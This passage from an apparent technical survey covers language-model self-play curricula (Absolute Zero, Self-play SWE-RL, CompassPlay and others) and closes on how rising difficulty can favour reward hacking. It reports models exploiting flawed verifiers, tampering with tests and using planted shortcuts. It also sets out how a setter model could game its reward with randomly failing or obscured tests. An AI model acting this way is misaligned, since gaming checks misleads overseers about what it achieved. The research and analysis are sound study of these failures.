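Even when regret is computed exactly, the levels with the highest regret may be ones where the learner has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the learner earns +1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do across both is choose at random, which earns 0 on average. A policy made for one of the mazes would earn 1 there, so the regret on each stays at 1. If ordinary mazes have a maximum reward of 0.9, their regret can't exceed 0.9, so the setter keeps choosing the T-mazes and the learner may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

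They tested this in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the learner can see which lever is correct, and it earns +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. In others it has to guess, and the rewards are +10 and −10. Guessing earns −9.7 on average, and a policy that knew the answer would earn 10, so the regret is 19.7. In the visible levels, regret is at most 2. Robust PLR, which used exact regret in this test, trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed when the answer was visible.

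Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round is ordinary robust PLR. The next excludes every level that the learner can't tell apart from those it has already practised, and updates the policy only in situations that don't occur in the earlier levels. This preserves the learner's behaviour in the earlier levels while it trains on the levels with the highest remaining regret. In the lever game, a learner trained with ReMiDi guessed as well as one trained with robust PLR and was always right when the answer was visible. On four simulated robots that could face either a walking task or an unguessable choice, ReMiDi averaged 193 to 344 points on walking, and robust PLR averaged −50 to 126.

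Selecting levels by p(1 − p) would avoid some of these traps. With 64 hidden levers, p is 1/64 and p(1 − p) is 0.015, so partly learned visible levels would score higher. But a learner that chooses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives both mazes the highest possible score. If it always turns left, it succeeds every time in one maze and never in the other, so both score zero and the learner stops practicing them.

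Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level. In others, errors in the regret estimates probably helped by keeping the setter from concentrating on the levels with the highest true regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi requires identifying which levels the learner can't tell apart, which was easy to compute in these tests but may be impractical in larger environments.

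## Language models that write their own training tasks

A language model can also act as a setter by writing mathematics or programming problems for itself or another model to solve, so practice no longer depends on a fixed pool of questions. But each new problem needs a reliable answer, and a problem of ideal difficulty may still teach nothing. Early systems, from 2025, rewarded the setter mainly for difficulty. Experiments from 2026 suggest that keeping bad tasks out of training matters more, and that even correct tasks can become useless over a long training run.

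### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both setter and learner. As setter, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As learner, it sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Python checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

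The learner tries each new task several times. If it succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the setter's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved four times. The highest rewards therefore go to tasks that the learner nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as rewarding moderate difficulty.

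A task enters training only if it passes a check that it is well formed and has a definite answer. Its program must run without errors, avoid a list of risky software packages and give the same output when run twice. The task-writing model's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

The process started with one trivial program that returned its input. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The average of the two final scores was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the original model had already learned from a lot of human-written code and text.

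R-Zero, also from 2025, trains a setter and a learner in turn on questions that come without a trusted answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives its setter's reward as

1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of the learner's answers that match its most common answer. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. It therefore measures disagreement, which isn't the same as difficulty. If the learner gives the same wrong answer every time, the setter earns nothing, as if the question were too easy. If a question is ambiguous and the learner splits evenly between two readings, the setter earns the full reward.

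### Self-play SWE-RL

A model that practises only on small programs of its own can learn the details of Python but not much of what real software contains. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, make this argument, and their system therefore starts from real code repositories. One model with 32 billion parameters, developed at Meta, plays both roles. As setter, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests and then breaks something. It submits

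- a patch that introduces the bug,
- a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug,
- a list of the relevant test files, a script that runs them and a program that reads the results.

The system deletes the repository's history before the learner starts, so that the learner can't look up the correct code there. The learner receives the broken code and the tests that the setter removed, which are its only description of what the code should do. It succeeds if all the specified tests pass. Before scoring, the system restores the original test files in case the learner has changed them.

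The validity gate is a series of consistency checks. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is added. Some of the failing tests must pass again after the setter weakens them, which shows that the bug is hidden. The system then repairs one changed file at a time. If repairing a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file is unrelated to the bug, and the system rejects the submission.

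When the learner fails to repair a bug, its failed attempt becomes a new bug for it to fix. The researchers hoped these bugs would resemble the mistakes programmers make. The researchers stopped after one such step because further steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

The setter's instructions also affected the results. When the researchers simply asked it to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best.

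Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a more complex set of 731. Throughout training, the model also outperformed one trained in the same repositories on human-written issues and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to a different kind of instruction. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so the overall gain is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between versions of the method could be.

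### The success rate that earns the setter most

In Self-play SWE-RL, a bug that fails the consistency checks earns the setter −1. A valid bug earns

1 − (1 + a)s if 0 < s < 1, and −a if s is 0 or 1,

where s is again the fraction of attempts that succeed. The researchers set a to 0.8 and typically gave the learner G = 8 attempts.

If the learner's true success rate p on a bug is very low, all eight attempts will probably fail, and the setter will receive the penalty. The best p for the setter is therefore low enough to earn a high reward but high enough that at least one attempt is likely to succeed.

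At s = 1 the first formula already gives −a, so the only exception is s = 0. There the setter gets −a instead of 1, a loss of 1 + a, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^G. Since s averages p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − (1 + a)p − (1 + a)(1 − p)^G.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1/G.

The penalty a drops out, so it doesn't affect which success rate is best. Setting a = 0 gives the Absolute Zero reward, which therefore has the same optimum.

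| Attempts per task (G) | Success rate with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.06 |

Wei and colleagues put the optimum for eight attempts at around 0.2. The difference between 0.2 and 0.26 hardly matters, because the curve is fairly flat there. The setter can expect 0.37 at p = 0.26 and 0.34 at p = 0.2, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.5.

The number of attempts matters much more. Raising it from 8 to 64 to measure difficulty more accurately would also push the setter towards tasks that the learner fails 94% of the time. In the earlier GSM8K experiment, moving on to a band of 0.125 to 0.375 made the learner worse, so even 0.26 may be a little low for some learners.

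### How a setter could earn full reward without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable setter could earn its maximum reward while the learner learned nothing useful. They base this on what the reward permits and don't report that it happened in their runs.

The most direct way is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The learner's success rate then stays at 26% whatever it does, as with the coin toss discussed earlier. Running the test twice and rejecting it if the results differ wouldn't be enough, because the two results would agree about 62% of the time.

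Stricter rules can also fail. The setter could make the result depend on a scrambled version of the submitted code. The same code would then always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail unpredictably. If the original code must pass, the setter can add an exception for it. If the setter can't change the tests at all, it can put the unpredictable failure into the program itself and make the code too obscure for the learner to find the failure.

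A setter with fewer options could keep adjusting the difficulty of one narrow kind of problem, for example by asking for the product of longer and longer numbers. It could also chain small problems together. If the learner solves each small problem 80% of the time, a task that requires six correct answers has a success rate of 26%. When the learner reaches 90%, the setter can require 13 correct answers, and at 95% it can require 26. The success rate stays close to the target, but the learner only practises the same kind of problem.

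A setter that exploits its reward more thoroughly can be a worse teacher, unlike a chess program, which plays better when it exploits the rules more thoroughly. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far self-play goes. They would base tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keep the setter close to the behaviour its instructions originally produced. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps training on human language. They add that, in practice, even a very capable setter might not find the random-failure strategy if it did not know how its training worked.

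### What happens without a validity gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the effect of removing the gate that filters tasks before training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks like those in Absolute Zero, in which the learner predicts a program's output. The gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, every task that the system could read entered training.

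They also varied the rewards. The setter always earned more when the learner failed, but the system judged failure against either the program's true output or the output the setter claimed. The learner earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. Under the agreement reward, if 12 of 16 answers were the same, each of those 12 earned 0.75.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces one whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems, which before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

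| Setter's reward based on | Learner's reward based on | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
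| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run without the gate ended near zero, far below where it started. With the gate, even learners whose reward never used true answers improved almost as much as the one whose reward did.

The runs failed in two ways. Within about 200 steps, learners with the agreement reward agreed almost completely on answers that were almost always wrong. Learners with the true-output reward failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how Python displays decimals.

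Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. The Python results strongly support this, but the results in the artificial language complicate it. In that language, learners rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate. The score of 0.58 without the gate is hard to distinguish from the scores of 0.60 to 0.63 with it, because each comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points. The researchers explain that the language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so a gate isn't needed to remove them. Stability therefore depends on the tasks having definite answers, whether a filter or the language ensures it.

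They also report that, when the learner was rewarded for agreement, giving the setter access to the true output sped up collapse in Python. They attribute this to the setter writing cleaner tasks, on which the learner's answers agree more easily. But in the artificial language, the same combination ended with higher accuracy than the one using claimed outputs (0.38 against 0.18), so the effect may not be general.

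### How much a gate can leak

Because a real gate will sometimes make mistakes, Pu and colleagues let a fraction of the rejected tasks through, using the claimed-output and agreement rewards.

| Rejected tasks admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

A 5% leak barely changed test accuracy. During training, however, the gap between how often the learner's answers agreed and how often they were right rose from 0.16 to 0.44, which was already a warning sign.

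The collapse at 40% did not show in a broader test score that included other kinds of problems. That score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Someone who looked only at this score would have thought that the model had learned little, when it had almost completely lost the skill it was practising.

In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of rejected tasks through. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. This is puzzling because the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Chance differences between runs may explain part of it, so neither result establishes that 5% is safe or unsafe. All the leak experiments used rewards computed without true answers, and a learner with a better reward might tolerate a larger leak.

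Even with a strict gate, progress stopped once the learner had exhausted the older tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside instead.

### Valid tasks that don't help

A task can pass every validity check and still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The learner tried to prove 3,323 theorems, with eight attempts at each per round. For every theorem it had not yet proved, a separate setter wrote a related but easier one.

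The setter received no reward for a theorem that the learner never proved or that was among the easiest 30% of the batch. For any other theorem, the reward was 1 − s multiplied by a score from a third model, the Guide, which judged whether the theorem was clearly stated and relevant to the unsolved theorem.

Without the Guide, the setter gradually turned to long theorems whose conclusions were lists of alternatives joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its output, but less than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The learner could prove these theorems some of the time, so they earned the setter good rewards. The setter produced more usable practice problems than with the Guide, but the learner solved fewer of the targets. This is close to the narrow practice that Wei and colleagues warned about, and it arose in ordinary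 training.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results and estimated that the version with the Guide would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% for the version without it. The gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates could vary, but the version with the Guide also led throughout the actual run. Showing the setter the unsolved theorems mattered more than the Guide. When the setter saw none of them and there was no Guide, self-play did no better on the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning.

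After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then and trained on its successes, so the result shows what long practice on a fixed set can achieve, but not that the smaller model is better at proving theorems in general.

The setter also needs the learner's answers to stay varied. With one common type of update, the learner soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a given task. Its success rate on each task moved towards 0 or 1, where the setter gets no reward, so the setter stopped learning.

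The Guide also needed some human judgment. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated theorems and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The Guide didn't learn during training, and the researchers expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

### Rewarding tasks that point towards the target

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help with chosen reference problems. For any problem with a known solution, one can calculate which direction of change in the learner's weights would most quickly make that solution more likely. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the new task's direction and that of the reference problems. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The setter can earn this reward only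 for tasks that the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The cosine reward is a substitute for measuring learning progress directly, and it takes less computation. An earlier method, SOAR, measures progress by training a copy of the learner on each group of new tasks and checking whether the copy improves. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps of SOAR took 109 processor-hours, while 200 steps with the cosine reward took 95.

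The reference set for programming self-play was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the setter never saw. The table gives averages over three programming and five mathematics benchmarks. Practice without a setter reward was run once, and the other two methods were run three times each.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| No reward for the setter | 55.0 | 48.0 |
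| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Cosine reward | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward beat the difficulty reward on all eight benchmarks. The average gain was larger in mathematics, at 2.7 points, but results also varied much more between runs there. The 32 reference problems gave the setter information that the difficulty reward doesn't provide, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without outside examples.

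In Lean, the setter exploited the cosine reward by copying. The reference was the proof of an already solved theorem, whose statement the setter saw. A copy of that theorem with different variable names needs nearly the same proof, so its cosine with the reference is close to 1. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct words and symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and a J of 0.9 then earns 0.09, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.35.

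With this change, self-play matched the difficulty reward's final results in 40% fewer processor-hours, though each method had only one run. The correction detects copying by wording alone, so it is less effective when the same idea appears in different words.

### Building checks into the task

Many useful tasks have no compiler or proof checker to verify answers. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a setter rewarded for medium difficulty may make tasks seem that hard by giving them faulty answers. They reward the setter as R-Zero does, based on the learner's success rate, but only for valid tasks.

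The checks come from a library of "skills", each containing rules and examples for one kind of task and programs that test whether a new task of that kind is sound. The system revises skills when the setter makes mistakes and creates new ones from tasks that the setter wrote without guidance. This gave gains of up to 42.9 points on using software tools and 12.0 on logic puzzles, but Huang and colleagues say the most striking improvements came from models that were poorly suited to the tasks at first.

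One of their checks also requires the learner's majority answer to match the setter's. This removes many tasks with wrong answer keys, but also sound tasks on which the learner usually makes the same mistake. Those may be among the most useful tasks for training it.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) requires the setter to complete a task before assigning it, as Alice did in asymmetric self-play. The setter explores a simulated environment, such as a set of phone-like apps, carries out a series of actions, and describes what it achieved. The system saves the final state and compares the learner's result with it, so every task is possible and has a definite check. But a learner that meets the request in another way could still fail if it leaves the environment in a different state.

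The setter can also save intermediate states, so that the learner earns partial credit for reaching them even if it fails the whole task. Without partial credit, a group of failed attempts normally gives no training signal, because every attempt earns the same reward. Let q_j be the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly j subtasks. If all G attempts fail, the chance that they all earn the same reward is the sum of q_j^G over every j. Suppose 90% of failed attempts complete no subtasks and 10% complete one. Then a group of eight failures has a 43% chance of giving no signal, instead of 100%.

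On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written tasks. The best competing self-play method reached about 52%. The setter earns a bonus for every subtask it saves, which gives it some incentive to add trivial ones. A filter removes repeated subtasks, but it can miss trivial ones that aren't repeats.

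### Predicting difficulty from inside the model

All these rewards require the learner to attempt every new task. For software tasks, one attempt can take tens of minutes. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replaced these attempts with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the internal activity of a language model. They first had a learner attempt a collection of generated tasks, then trained the probe to predict which tasks the learner would solve one, two or three times out of eight. They based this range on the optimum that Wei and colleagues had calculated. During the setter's training, its reward for a valid task was the probe's score.

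The researchers then checked the results with real attempts. For programming puzzles, the share of tasks in the desired range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter learner and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For bugs in real software, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though they used three attempts and a wider range. Even after training, at least four fifths of the tasks were invalid, too easy or too hard. These figures don't measure how much a learner gains from practising on the tasks.

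A fixed probe also led the setter to concentrate on one topic. Rewarding the setter by the lowest score from several probes reduced this, and the setter still produced 86% more tasks in the desired range than the untrained setter. But a probe describes the learner at the time of the original attempts, so it would become outdated if the learner kept improving.

### How much the difficulty reward adds

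Some of these experiments suggest that rewarding the setter for difficulty adds little. Wei and colleagues tried a version in which the setter earned 1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 otherwise, and it did almost as well as the full reward. They suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy, and a single number too uninformative, to teach the setter what makes a bug difficult. *CompassPlay* reports that the difficulty reward added about two points in programming and nothing in mathematics compared with giving the setter no reward.

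Bailey and colleagues, however, found that freezing the setter clearly hurt. The learner soon mastered what the frozen setter could write, and the number of useful tasks fell. The results may differ because the other two experiments used one set of weights for both setter and learner, so training the learner also changed the tasks, even when the setter received no reward for difficulty. Bailey and colleagues used separate models, so their frozen setter couldn't change.

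Wei and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that a learner trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept generating new bugs, although the saved bugs were valid and solvable. Changing the tasks as the learner changes therefore seems to matter more than the exact reward for difficulty, at least in runs of 150 to 200 steps. The drift that Bailey and colleagues saw took longer to appear, so short runs provide little evidence about which reward is safest over a long run.

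## How rising difficulty can favour exploits over honest solutions

Even when every task is sound, a curriculum can steer a learner towards reward hacking if the verifier has a flaw. Honest solutions usually become rarer as tasks get harder, but an exploit may work just as well on a hard task as on an easy one. Exploits then make up a growing share of the rewarded attempts, and a controller that relies on the measured success rate can respond by making the tasks harder still. Simple arithmetic shows that this could happen, but there is less evidence that it does, because the relevant experiments either test models that have finished training or train models without an adaptive controller.

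### The share of successes that are exploits

Suppose a language model is learning to write programs, and the verifier runs each program on a few tests. On 1% of attempts, the model produces something that passes the tests without solving the problem, and this rate is the same at every difficulty. If exploits succeed on a fraction e of all attempts and honest solutions on a fraction h, the share of successes that are exploits is

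e/(e + h).

If a model's honest success rate falls from 60% to 2% of attempts while it keeps exploiting in 1% of them, exploits rise from 1.6% of its successes to a third.

GRPO also gives each success a larger advantage when successes are rare. The table calculates this advantage with the large-group formula, where p = e + h.

| Honest success | Exploits as a share of successes | Advantage of each success |
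|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 17% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 33% | 5.7 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 8.1 |

Exploits and honest solutions to the same problem get the same advantage, so a larger advantage doesn't change the ratio between the two. But each exploit moves the model about seven times as far when the honest success rate is 2% as when it is 60%. Small groups limit this effect, since the advantage can't exceed √7, or about 2.6, in a group of eight.

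*DAPO*'s filter strengthens the effect by replacing groups in which every attempt failed. With groups of eight, a filtered batch contains about 0.08 exploits per group when 60% of attempts succeed honestly, and about 0.37 when 2% do.

Whether the model learns to exploit more often also depends on how often the exploit works. If the model's honest skill stays fixed, training makes exploit attempts more common when they succeed more often than the average attempt. A trick that works half the time therefore becomes less common on tasks where honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, and more common where they succeed 20% of the time. A trick that always works becomes more common at any difficulty, but the model learns it faster on hard tasks.

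*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes some arithmetic experiments that fit this account. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. By the same reasoning, this flaw should become worth exploiting on problems that the model solves less than half the time.

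Verifiers may also reject more honest solutions to hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter. If the verifier in the programming example rejected half of the honest solutions, honest success of 2% would earn rewards on only 1% of attempts, and exploits would make up half of the rewarded attempts instead of a third. (The verifier they cite had no reference answers to work from, and the measurements come from outside reinforcement learning.)

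### A controller that holds the pass rate at 50%

Suppose a controller adjusts the difficulty to keep the measured success rate at 50%. The verifier counts exploits as successes, so honest solutions only have to account for the rest of that 50%. The last column of the table assumes that exploits always work when the model tries them.

| Exploits, as a share of all attempts | Honest successes, as a share of all attempts | Exploits as a share of successes | Success rate of honest attempts |
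|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 29% |
| 45% | 5% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When a controller targets a 50% success rate and exploits account for 30 percentage points, it holds honest success at 20. As exploits rise to 50 points, the controller keeps raising difficulty and honest success falls to zero. Once exploits exceed 50 points, no task is hard enough to bring the measured rate back down to 50%. Until then, the designer sees a steady success rate and rising difficulty, as in a run that is going well.

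On a fixed set of tasks, honest progress would raise the average success rate, and an exploit that worked less often than the average would no longer be worth using. The controller prevents this by making the tasks harder until honest success falls back to its earlier rate. Because this holds the average at 50%, an exploit that works more than half the time remains worth using for the whole run.

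A curriculum that aims for a 25% success rate is more vulnerable to exploits than one that aims for 50%. An exploit has to work more often than the target rate to spread, and difficulty rises unchecked once exploits alone reach that rate. RLVE's controllers add a level only when accuracy reaches 90%, so their difficulty would rise unchecked only if exploits alone reached 90%.

This is a simple model. It assumes that

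- exploits are equally common and work equally well at every difficulty,
- the verifier never catches them,
- the controller responds at once, and
- difficulty has no upper limit.

It also leaves out any penalty that keeps the model near its starting behaviour, and doesn't predict how quickly exploits spread. If exploits become harder at the same rate as honest solutions, the share of successes that come from exploits doesn't change with difficulty.

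### What finished models do on harder tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) had 13 models use ordinary computer tools to complete multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs. Each step had a standard version and a hard version with more data, tighter time and memory limits, and extra hidden checks. The same shortcuts were available in both. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of six models used an exploit.

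| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for models that started at zero are too small to be statistically significant individually, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hard versions also contained decoys, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase. If difficulty does explain most of the increase, the simple model's assumption that exploits stay equally common as tasks get harder is too cautious.

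Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each task needed the results of the one before. Exploits became much more common in chains of five tasks, the shortest chains with a step whose result the model couldn't check for itself.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, and could look for a hidden solution or exploit a bug in the game. For most models and games, they used the shortcuts more often as difficulty increased. Each model played each level of each game only ten times, so each measured rate of shortcut use could have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

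In a separate test with longer series of Wordle games, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. The model was not trained between games, but it could see its earlier ones.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the extreme case of difficulty. No correct solution can pass the tests in its programming tasks, so every success is an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models exploited as many as 76% of the tasks in the realistic versions of ImpossibleBench.

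These three benchmarks test models after training. They show that models are more likely to use exploits when honest solutions are difficult, but not whether models learn to do this by training on hard tasks.

### Task order and exploits during training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. A flaw in the verifier let the model influence how its own programs were tested. They measured the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of all attempts were exploits.

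The researchers compared eight orders of the same problems. Four were baselines: random, easiest first, most exploit-prone first and most exploit-prone last. The other four were designed to delay exploits and selected with a simulator. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. The researchers trained it on ten runs of a smaller model to predict how results on one problem change the model's behaviour on others. In tests on eight training set-ups not used in its training, its predictions of the typical onset of exploits were off by 11.3% on average.

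In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders than with the four baselines. Ordering problems from easiest to hardest led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when honest successes on them are too rare to compete with exploits the model has already found. This matches the selection effect from the start of the section, but they offer it only as a possible explanation. They fixed every order in advance, so these runs don't test the effect of a controller's feedback.

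Exploitation also began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. If a curriculum generates extra answers to hard questions, as *Reinforce-Ada* proposes, the model might therefore find more exploits where honest solutions are scarce.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly designed rewards. Deng and colleagues credit it with showing that how often a model uses exploits at the start of training helps predict the onset of reward hacking. In Deng and colleagues' own runs, however, a model that used exploits more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset.

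A mathematical analysis from September 2026 gives a more general condition for exploits to gain ground. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the share q of accepted answers that are exploits. Let s_E, s_H and s_R be the directions of change in the model's weights that most quickly make exploits, honest solutions and rejected answers more likely. With very small, noise-free updates, q grows when

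(s_E − s_H) · (s_H − s_R) + q × |s_E − s_H|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer honest solutions over failures also makes the model prefer exploits over honest solutions. It can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of exploits. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so exploits can reinforce their own growth.

In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so exploits become more common relative to honest solutions only when they make up more than half of successes. If 1% of attempts succeed through exploits, fewer than 1% must succeed honestly. This condition is stricter than the one from the earlier comparison of exploit attempts with average attempts, because training now also reinforces honest solutions, whereas that comparison held the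 model's honest skill fixed.

Exploits can start gaining on honest solutions sooner if they work on many problems. Suppose 16 problems share the same exploit, but each needs its own honest solution. The exploit is reinforced on all 16, so it gains on the honest solutions once their success rate falls below 16%. In practice, honest skills also carry over between problems, so the threshold could be much lower.

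Moya and colleagues simulated training in which exploits initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of successes. At 10%, both the reward and the rate of correct answers rose. At 30%, the rate of correct answers rose at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout, while the reward kept rising. They didn't vary difficulty, but a curriculum that raised the share of exploits from 10% to 50% could in principle turn a rising rate of correct answers into a falling one.

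Gupta and Joshi also discuss models that can alter their own verifier. Such a model may try to exploit it, fail and stop, then try again later and succeed. They write that exploits return most readily when honest reward is scarce, as the selection effect predicts, but only one of their 58 studies supports this. In that study, Phi-4-mini ended up exploiting in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

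### Evidence that points the other way

Khalifa and colleagues found a smaller share of exploits on harder problems. They trained models on an arithmetic game in which the model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the test, then tried three of them on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of fairly easy problems, between 17% and 41% of the answers that passed the visible tests were exploits. On harder LeetCode problems, the figure was 10% to 14%.

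The researchers suggest that exploits are harder to carry out on LeetCode. If so, the simple model's assumption that exploits work equally well at every difficulty fails here, and rising difficulty would reduce the share of exploits. But the two collections differ in more than difficulty, and the researchers used another language model to decide which answers were exploits.

Many models also don't discover exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the game with reinforcement learning alone, six didn't learn to exploit the test. If a model never uses an exploit, making the tasks harder doesn't increase the exploit's share of successes.

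The same experiments contain some evidence for the scarcity argument. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the six resistant models on example solutions from another model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes produced when it couldn't find a correct solution. Two of the six then learned to exploit in 80% to 90% of attempts. In the runs where exploits became common, they did so as honest performance levelled off or fell. The lack of honest progress may have encouraged exploits, but exploits may also have displaced honest solutions.

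### Audits, stricter checks and a limit on difficulty

A designer can't detect exploits from the training record without another source of information about correctness. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are exploits. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training and its record are the same. A 50% success rate is therefore no evidence that half the attempts succeeded honestly.

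One way to detect exploits is to include a few tasks that have no correct answer, as ImpossibleBench does. Any success on these tasks reveals an exploit, but training shouldn't reward it, because the reward could only reinforce exploiting.

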